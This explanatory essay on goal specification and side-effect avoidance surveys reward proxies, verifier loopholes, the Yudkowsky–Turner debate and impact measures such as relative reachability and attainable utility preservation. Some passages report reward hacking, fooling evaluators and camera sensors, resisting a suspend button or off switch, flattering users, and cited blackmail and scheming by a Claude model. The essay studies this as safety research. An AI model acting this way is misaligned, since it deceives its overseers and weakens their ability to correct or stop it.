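# Can current machine-learning tools express goals like minimal externalities, and what would better specification tools require?

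## What it means to give a machine a goal, and what an externality is

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Goal specification is the part of that field that studies how to state those goals in a form that a training process or a running program can use. Many of these goals involve doing a task without doing much harm to anything else. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a system that plans how to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but disapprove of one to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and damage the biosphere. They want a cure "without doing anything drastic", but naive attempts to write that as a formula usually reward behaviour that nobody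 intended.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on parties who had no say in it. Whether current machine learning can express a goal like "do the task with minimal externalities" depends first on how a machine-learning system gets its goals.

### How a goal gets into a model

The language models behind today's AI assistants are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which encodes a lot of information about the world, plausibly including what people mind having done to them,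 but has not been trained for a particular task.

Post-training gives the model a goal. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives scores for them. The scores may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and coding, from a program that checks the answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option for tasks with no single right answer. Developers split quality into written criteria, a language model judges the answer against each one, and a formula combines the judgements into a single number.

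Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, show how it fits a language model. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

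π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. Training searches for weights that make the average of that number as high as possible. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the target for problems with a known answer a as the average of r(y, a) over the problems and the model's answers y to each, where r records whether y agrees with a. In practice, the training software repeatedly samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

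No one writes a goal into the model itself. The reward function is part of the training software, and the developer ships the policy, which runs without it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines a goal as a summary of what an entity is attempting to achieve, which is worth talking about when it helps predict what the entity will do. By this definition, a finished model has the goal of avoiding harm to bystanders if that description predicts its behaviour, including in situations that training never covered. A user can also put a goal in the prompt. Adding "and change nothing else" changes the input x and therefore the probability of every answer, though by how much depends on the earlier training.

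The reward is usually a measurable proxy for what the designers want. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to play video games for points. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game the programmers cared about. A more capable learner is better at finding such glitches.

Some gaps in a proxy are harder to notice. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the verifiers (programs that decide whether an agent did its task) in two collections of office and household chores for AI agents. One chore is to send payment requests to the coworkers who still owe money for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sends the last one twice also passes. Three published training methods that compute rewards from these tests would give both runs the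 same maximum reward, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate request.

### Side effects, permission and externalities

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to cancel next Tuesday's meeting of a weekly series, and the assistant deletes the whole series. The deletion is a side effect, a change that the task did not call for. It is also a breach of authorisation, because the authorisation boundary (the set of changes the manager had permitted) included only one cancellation. And it is an externality, because her colleagues lose a standing meeting without being asked.

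Small changes to the story show how side effects, breaches and externalities differ. Suppose the assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting and does nothing else, but a contractor has already bought a train ticket to attend. The contractor bears an externality, although there was no side effect and no breach. If the assistant also deletes the manager's private notes on the series, the deletion is a side effect and a breach, but only she bears the loss, so it is not an externality. If she has given the assistant standing permission to tidy her calendar and it also clears an expired reminder, that is a side effect, but it breaches nothing and harms nobody.

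Each also takes different information to detect. A program can find side effects by comparing the calendar before and after the task, provided it has a list of the changes the task required. To find a breach, it needs a record of what the manager allowed. Counting the contractor's train ticket, which isn't in the calendar, requires someone to know who else a change affects and how much they mind.

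Korinek and Balwit base their account of alignment on this last point. They say that an AI system creates an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without the beneficiary compensating them. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on third parties. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. The same software and the same damage could reflect either kind of failure. If Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the failure is one of social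 alignment.

This limits what a better tool for conveying an operator's wishes can achieve. If the manager doesn't care about the contractor, an assistant perfectly aligned with her won't protect him either. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment will generally need outside intervention, through norms, laws and markets, as well as better engineering.

### From the frame problem to the vase

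AI researchers ran into a related problem long before language models. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified what they called the frame problem while trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving it gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. But in classical logic, the two rules alone imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving the object changed its colour.

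One can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged. But M actions and N properties need almost M × N such rules, or nearly a hundred thousand for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians instead looked for a way to state a default, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this technical problem is more or less solved, but philosophers still dispute the wider problem of how a robot could determine which of innumerable facts to reconsider after it acts. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, and also its record of where a spoon is if the spoon was in the cup.

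The frame problem is about predicting what will stay the same. In a software specification, a frame condition states what must stay the same. In the work-dinner chore, the three requests are the required result, and part of the frame condition is that there must be no fourth.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to give AI agents frame conditions that they could obey. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole and leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files. Their remedy was a pair of constraints:

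- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true of something at the start, it must still be true of that thing after every action. The agent need not repair violations that it found on arrival. This constraint overrides the user's order.
- **restore(C)**: whatever satisfied C at the start must satisfy it again when the plan ends. Here the user's order wins if the two conflict.

The planner, the program that assembles the agent's actions, checks the effects of each new action against every constraint. Suppose the agent must not delete files that have no backup on tape, and a new action would delete one. The agent can copy the file to tape first, or it can drop the deletion and look for another way to free the space. If there is none, it should refuse the request. The check is fast, but someone has to write the constraints, and the method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about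 its starting point, is the only cause of change, and can predict the result of every action.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) extended the problem to systems that learn from rewards. In its example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and any number of other things. A reward function that covers only the box gives no weight to any of them, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The paper suggested, among other approaches, a general penalty for changing the environment, which later researchers developed into impact measures.

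"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The paper considers this proxy reasonable because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so unplanned changes will be bad on average. But the proxy misses harm that the task itself causes, such as the contractor's ticket.

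### Why minimal is not zero

An agent that must not burden anyone can do almost nothing, since even an email takes up somebody's attention. Weld and Etzioni observed that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and that the question is how many. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about whole economies. They argue that an AI system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, and that the aim is to account properly for the externalities.

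That takes weights. A simple way to write the goal is to have the agent choose the policy π that maximises

V(π) − λ × [w₁c₁(π) + w₂c₂(π) + …]

where V is the value of getting the task done, c₁ is the cost to the first person affected, w₁ is how much that person's cost counts, and λ sets the exchange rate between the task and everyone else. With λ at zero the agent ignores other people. With λ high enough it does nothing. The designer must also decide whether a benefit counts as a negative cost, because if it does the formula pays the agent for favours that nobody requested.

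Ranking the aims removes the need for λ. The machine must do the task, and among the ways of doing it, choose the one that does the least harm to others. But this allows any harm that the task can't be done without, and it still requires weights on different people. Suppose one plan takes an hour from each of ten colleagues and another takes eight hours from a single colleague. Minimising the total hours lost favours the second plan. A rule that protects whoever ends up worst off favours the first, if they all start equally well off. Both rules are standard in welfare economics, and machine learning can't determine which is right.

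A designer also cannot simply leave the choice to the people affected. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can avoid this kind of problem unless it lets one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering. People generally agree on many important comparisons, such as that saving lives is desirable, and a system counts as socially aligned if its choices never contradict those comparisons. Larger groups tend to agree on fewer of them.

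### Three senses of "express"

People who disagree about whether current tools can express such a goal are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the goal can be represented in principle, that is, whether some reward function gives higher totals to better behaviour in every case that matters. Representing it is harder if the reward must be Markov, depending only on the present state and action. The question also presupposes that somebody has decided how much weight each consideration gets.

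Training also requires a reward function that a person or program can compute for many thousands of examples of behaviour, and even a perfect one is useless otherwise. For the cancelled meeting, the scorer would have to find out about the train ticket.

The last question is whether training can instil the goal, so that the finished policy pursues it in situations that training didn't cover. A model could score perfectly on a million practice calendars and still wipe a shared folder the first time it works on a file server.

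Amodei and colleagues sort accidents in nearly the same way: the designer wrote the wrong objective, had the right one but lacked the resources to evaluate it often enough, or had the right one but the learning went wrong. Korinek and Balwit begin earlier, with people who may not know what they want. Their steps are to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it.

Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the next, and developers don't always have to achieve them in order. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, skips the scoring. Developers show the model examples of good conduct and hope it learns the goal behind them, which might work even if nobody could write that goal down.

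## The view that present training is too crude to aim at such goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this hope is badly misplaced. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on aligning smarter-than-human AI, and Soares is its president. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting that an artificial general intelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They restated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplements.

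These arguments are about extinction, but points 16 to 20 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list concern training in general and would apply to any goal that refers to the world outside the training software. Yudkowsky also asks for much less than minimal externalities, since he would settle for a powerful system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. If current methods can't achieve that, they can't keep such a system's externalities minimal either.

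The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts a network according to a score that software computes from the network's inputs and outputs.
2. An effect that leaves no trace in that record doesn't change the score.
3. Many different aims would lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, and training has no direct way to pick the intended one.
4. Where people supply the scores, they make regular mistakes, and the network can learn those too.

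So nothing in the process ties the finished system's aim to the people and things it is meant to leave alone.

### The broom and the cauldron

In the Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) starts with a simpler case, in which a programmer writes the goal directly into the machine. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey had instead used a program that gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The program predicts the average score each action would lead to, then picks an action with a high predicted average.

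One problem with this score is that it leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

The other fault is that the goal has no natural stopping point. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full. When that probability is 0.999, the broom can still gain up to 0.001 by fetching more water in case there is a leak, and the score doesn't penalize it for using spare buckets.

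A penalty for harm to other people would help. The broom would stop if another bucket did the neighbours more than 0.001 worth of damage. But it would stop only for damage that the formula counts, and a demand for *minimal* damage can be as open-ended as a demand for a full cauldron. The broom might keep working to reduce tiny risks to the neighbours. Soares makes a similar complaint about Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. A robot that followed this law strictly would have to intervene constantly in people's lives to prevent even the slightest risks.

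Mickey wanted the broom to "not try too hard", which is difficult to formalise. Soares and his colleagues ran into the same problem with a suspend button. If being suspended scores differently from filling the cauldron, the broom has a reason to press the button itself or to stop Mickey from pressing it. They tried giving the two outcomes the same expected score. The broom then leaves the button alone, but it plans as if nobody will ever press it, so it would approve a software update that deletes the button as dead code.

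More computing power wouldn't fix this. Soares notes that anyone with an unlimited computer could write a perfect chess program by searching every possible game, but he says he could not use the same computer to make a smarter-than-human system "put a strawberry on a plate without producing any catastrophic side-effects". This goal is very close to doing a task with minimal externalities, and he considers it one of the simplest a designer might want. He would begin with limited tasks of this kind.

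### What the score leaves out

According to point 19 of *AGI Ruin*, machine learning offers no known way to make a system's goals refer to particular things in its environment, as Mickey's program refers to the cauldron. Training works with sense data, rewards (numbers it raises) and losses (numbers it lowers), so at best it can aim a system at some function of those. Alignment researchers call a closely related difficulty the pointers problem.

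Yudkowsky says no one knows how to score a webcam's picture so that every world that produces the right picture is safe for the people outside the webcam. Suppose Mickey trains the broom with a camera over the workshop floor and deducts points when the picture shows a puddle. The broom loses no points for water that drains through the boards into the cellar, and it can score as well by taping a photograph of a dry floor over the lens as by keeping the floor dry. Mickey can put another camera in the cellar, but the broom could still flood places he isn't monitoring, such as the garden.

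This problem is worse for externalities than for most tasks. The person who orders a task usually looks at the result, but an externality may affect someone the developer has never heard of, such as the contractor with the train ticket. Developers can collect complaints and sensor readings, but they have to know where to look. The problem is less serious inside a closed environment such as a practice calendar, where software can record every change.

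### One behaviour, many aims

Yudkowsky argues in point 16 that even if the score were perfect and counted every cost, training on it wouldn't produce a system that pursues what the score measures. His evidence is that natural selection favoured our ancestors only for their genetic fitness, yet people don't treat fitness as their goal, and many use birth control.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples from simpler animals. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed them in winter. Evolution could produce an urge more easily than a brain that understands winter. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. Similarly, an agent that loses points whenever somebody complains could end up working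 hard to prevent complaints while doing nothing about harm that nobody notices.

Another of the book's supplements, on why an AI might pursue something other than its training target, describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, and it would most likely have some mixture of them.

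*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, makes this step more exact. It considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. To predict how strongly training will favour a pattern of thought, one works out which actions the pattern would produce and what those actions lead to. Suppose one pattern is to always avoid harming bystanders, and another is to avoid harming them only when the score would register the harm. If both produce the same actions in every training episode, the reward can't favour one over the other. Training might still favour one for another reason, perhaps because it is simpler for the network to learn, but the developer doesn't control that through the score.

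Engineers can ordinarily open a machine and inspect it. Yudkowsky argues in his point 17 that AI developers have no general method for putting a chosen property inside a network or verifying that it is there. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company wanted a truth-seeking AI and got one that flattered users and sometimes answered as if it were Musk. xAI eventually had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. The episode is good evidence that developers fix symptoms rather than causes, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better, since the failure may be partly specific to xAI.

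Differences between systems' aims show up in their behaviour when they meet situations unlike their training. Yudkowsky expects skill to carry over to these situations better than good intentions do, because experience corrects false beliefs. For example, an assistant that has the train timetable wrong will miss trains and score badly, but indifference to the contractor won't lower its score unless somebody scores his loss. This argument is a reason to expect trouble, but experiments on misgeneralisation in trained agents are a better guide to how much trouble to expect.

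### Raters who all make the same mistake

Human raters can consider things that an automatic score leaves out, such as neighbours and cellars. But Yudkowsky argues in point 20 that they also make systematic errors, and that a system which learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn those errors too. If it then looks for whatever would get the highest rating, it will tend to find the cases that raters get wrong.

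Suppose raters are comparing two plans. One takes ten minutes from a colleague mentioned in the transcript, and the other takes an hour from each of five strangers who aren't mentioned. Raters who think only about the people in the transcript will always choose the second plan. Collecting more ratings won't help, because averaging removes errors that vary randomly between ratings but not an error that all the raters share. The extra ratings only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

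Point 18 is that a reward from humans is an unreliable measure of alignment, because a system can also get it by deceiving or replacing those humans. Externalities could involve milder versions of this problem. For example, if a contractor never finds out that the system caused his meeting to be cancelled, he can't report it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that chatbots already show something like this problem. Their training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're helpful" equally well, and they have flattered users, in some cases to the point of feeding psychosis. This is fair evidence that approval is a poor proxy for helpfulness. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots' goals, since a model that sincerely aimed to help but had a crude idea of helpfulness might also flatter people.

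### Sigmoids and the textbook from the future

Yudkowsky says explicitly that he isn't claiming anything is impossible in principle, and he uses an example from the history of machine learning to explain the difference between that claim and his own.

Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total x through an activation function. For decades most networks used sigmoids, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To train a network with many layers, an algorithm sends a correction backwards through them, and at each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of the activation function. This sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, those slopes alone shrink the correction by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers hardly learn. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for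 any positive x, so it doesn't shrink the correction there.

ReLUs are simpler than sigmoids and work much better, yet the field took decades to adopt them. Yudkowsky suspects that alignment also has simple, robust solutions. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but that without it people will use more complicated methods that work less well, as they did with sigmoids.

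Researchers were slow to adopt ReLUs, but the delay was safe because a network that failed to learn did no harm. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on his belief that researchers won't be able to try again after a dangerous AI fails. Someone who expects failures to stay small and recoverable could accept all his claims about training and still expect the tools to improve in time. Most externalities from today's agents, such as a deleted meeting, are recoverable.

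### Turner's reply: reward as a chisel

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the plan that this argument attacks. The plan is to find an objective that a very capable agent could safely pursue (outer alignment) and to get the agent to pursue exactly that objective (inner alignment). Turner agrees that both are extremely hard, but he thinks neither is necessary.

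His reason lies in what a reward does during training. In the simplest form of policy-gradient learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, each answer y to a prompt x leads to this update:

change in weights = step size × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The reward r sets how far to move them, and a negative r reverses the direction. The update doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Animal trainers work this way when they reward a dog for doing half of a trick, although they want the whole trick.

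Turner adds that developers shouldn't build an agent that does care about its score. An agent that wants a clever evaluator to believe its plan will produce many diamonds has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist. An agent that cares about the diamonds themselves has no reason to look for those plans. By the same reasoning, an agent that minimises recorded harm would be satisfied if harm went unrecorded, so developers should want one that cares about the harm itself. They could produce such an agent even with a score that has gaps.

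Turner cites people as evidence that this can work. He argues that human values didn't come from training people to pursue a flawless grading procedure. Parents might scold a child for waking the neighbours and for a few dozen similar things, and the child may grow into an adult who worries about strangers on the other side of the world, even though nobody ever graded that worry. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in point 19, saying that humans ended up caring about things in their environment "at least partially". He thinks this can happen by accident, but that nobody knows how to bring it about on purpose.

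The human example refutes the strongest version of the argument, in which a score that misses some externalities could never produce a system that cares about them, but it doesn't show how to build such a system. *Reward Function Design*, a later essay on the same problem, describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that reward functions can produce agents that aren't ruthless, but its purpose is to find out how they do it. People also have a mixed record on externalities. Those who care about their neighbours still drive cars and heat their houses with coal, which is why economists have a theory of externalities.

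Turner's argument resolves only part of the difficulty. He claims that developers could control what a network learns through its rewards "if we knew what we were doing". He agrees that nobody can write a grader for making one strawberry and then doing nothing else, and denies only that this failure shows how hard it would be to train the right concerns into a network by other means. So a high score in training still doesn't show that a system has learned any concern for side effects the score left out, and developers have no theory that predicts which concerns a given course of rewards will produce.

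### The 2025 answers

The book's supplements are closer to Turner on the role of reward than one might expect. The barn painter ends up with an assortment of drives that happened to get the barn painted, rather than a desire for a high score. This is roughly what a chisel in unskilled hands would produce. The disagreement is about how close the result will be to what the developers wanted.

Critics have also challenged the analogy with evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like breeding. The difference matters because a breeder has a goal and can change the test when the animals turn out badly. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* anticipates such objections and says that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no parallel in biology, is likely to run into complications.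 This is more an assertion than an argument, and it gives up much of the support that the squirrel example provided.

The good behaviour of current models challenges this view more directly. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that an AI which deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical conditions. It argues that only edge cases can distinguish them and considers those cases worrying, citing blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Lawfare's review of the book counts the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled. That seems right, because they show that many aims are compatible with good conduct in training, but not that training usually produces a bad one. For externalities, the informative cases are those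 in which an agent can finish its task more easily by harming others in a way that its training never scored.

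## The view that low impact can be written as a formula

Nobody can list everything that a training score leaves out, so some researchers have tried to penalise change itself. They use an impact measure, which is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world. With such a penalty, Mickey's broom would lose points for flooding the cellar even if nobody had thought about the cellar.

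Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an alignment theory website, explains why low impact might be easier to teach an AI than what people value. To tell an AI which effects are bad, a designer needs a long list of things that matter to people, and one missing item could be disastrous. "Have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a short formula or a manageable amount of training could convey. Suppose an AI has to paint all cars pink and considers using paint made of tiny self-copying machines that would keep going after the last car is done. A designer who had never imagined such paint couldn't have put it on a list, but a penalty on change would still discourage it, because the paint changes the world far more than the task requires.

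This would suit externalities well because the penalty could protect people the designer has never heard of, though it would still be only a proxy for harm.

### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much the impact counts. They put a ceiling on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous success.

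Their baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being blocked. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

The two worlds differ at least slightly almost everywhere. Arbital's example is that twitching a thumb will eventually shift atoms on the other side of the galaxy by an infinitesimal amount. If the penalty counted how many things an action affects, every action would get the maximum penalty, and the penalty would no longer influence the AI's choices. An AI with a crude model of the world might behave well in training because most of its actions seem to affect very little, but the penalty would stop restraining it once it learned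 enough physics to see that everything affects everything.

Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is to describe the world coarsely, using millions or billions of measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. If V is one possible set of values for all these measurements, then

R = the largest value, over all possible V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

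where P(V | X) is the probability of those values if the AI is on. None of the measurements needs to matter in itself. The idea is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

Using probabilities also deals with chaotic events. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, changes his vote and swings an election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change and the AI receives almost no penalty. Arbital warns that this kind of patch might also excuse an AI for releasing poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

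Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI which already controlled the world could set all the measurements to any values, so their penalty has to deter the AI before it gains that control. A program also couldn't calculate the penalty for the real world, which is why later researchers turned to much smaller worlds.

### Measuring what the agent can still do

In a gridworld, an agent moves around a small board of squares, and a program can often work out every situation that could arise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used gridworlds to study two separate choices in an impact penalty: the baseline, and the measure of how far the agent has departed from it. At each step the agent receives

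r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them and β is the penalty weight.

Measuring deviation by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break two eggs for an omelette would then have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

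Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, γⁿ if its quickest route from s to x takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, so reach is lower for states that take more steps to get to. Breaking a vase makes it impossible to reach any state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable.

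Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, each of which represents another goal that the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as it could, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In the simpler form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent receives

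R(s, a) − λ × the average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. A factory robot that wrecks a machine can no longer make any of the products the machine was for. So an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the right one, and the designers can correct the reward function after they notice a mistake.

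The vertical bars in the formula make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. This is meant to stop the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. The drawback is that the penalty also applies to improvements, including benefits to other people.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. In addition to its task reward, the agent receives

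β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

where F(i) is the probability that the next job is i, nᵢ is the number of steps the job would take from the agent's present state, and n′ᵢ is the number it would take from the baseline state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of nᵢ and n′ᵢ, the agent gains nothing by making a job easier than it would have been. In an environment without chance, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The paper proves that an agent with no task of its own then can't do better than follow the baseline.

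### A vase, a detour and a penalty weight

Suppose an agent earns 10 if it takes the shortest route and breaks a vase, and 8 if it walks round. It has one auxiliary goal, putting flowers in the vase, which is worth 5 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. Doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so AUP gives:

- break the vase: 10 − λ × |0 − 5| = 10 − 5λ
- walk round it: 8 − λ × |5 − 5| = 8

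The detour scores higher when 5λ is more than 2, so λ must exceed 0.4. At λ = 0.3, breaking the vase still scores 8.5, compared with 8 for the detour.

Now suppose the auxiliary goal is to look out of the window, which is worth 5 whether or not the vase is broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is λ × |5 − 5| = 0, so the agent breaks it no matter how large λ is.

A very high weight can instead stop the agent from acting. In the flower example, suppose the detour takes a little time and so lowers the value of that goal from 5 to 4.9. The detour is now worth 8 − 0.1λ. Standing still is worth 0, so the agent won't move once λ is above 80. The designer needs a weight between about 0.41 and 80, and in a more complicated case the range could be much narrower.

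None of these numbers depends on what the vase is worth to its owner, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking an heirloom as for breaking a jam jar that holds flowers equally well.

### Which world to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent has to reach a goal square nearby. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained on relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone, so the penalty made the diner worse off.

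The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every later step for having rescued it. Agents with the usual discounted form of relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been.

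Under stepwise inaction, the agent compares the present with what would have happened if it had skipped only its latest action. It is penalized once for moving the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well with this baseline on the sushi and vase boards. Agents using either measure also avoided pushing a box into a corner from which it couldn't be recovered. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They chose each penalty weight by how well the agent did on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which a designer outside a laboratory wouldn't have.

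Stepwise inaction handles delayed effects less well. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, and to compare the two futures. The penalty then applies when the agent lets go of the vase.

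Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this remedy isn't always enough. Their agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Later penalties are measured against that outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had never left home.

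For relative reachability with discounting, each baseline fails in one of these cases. The first two columns show experimental results, and the third comes from working through the example.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

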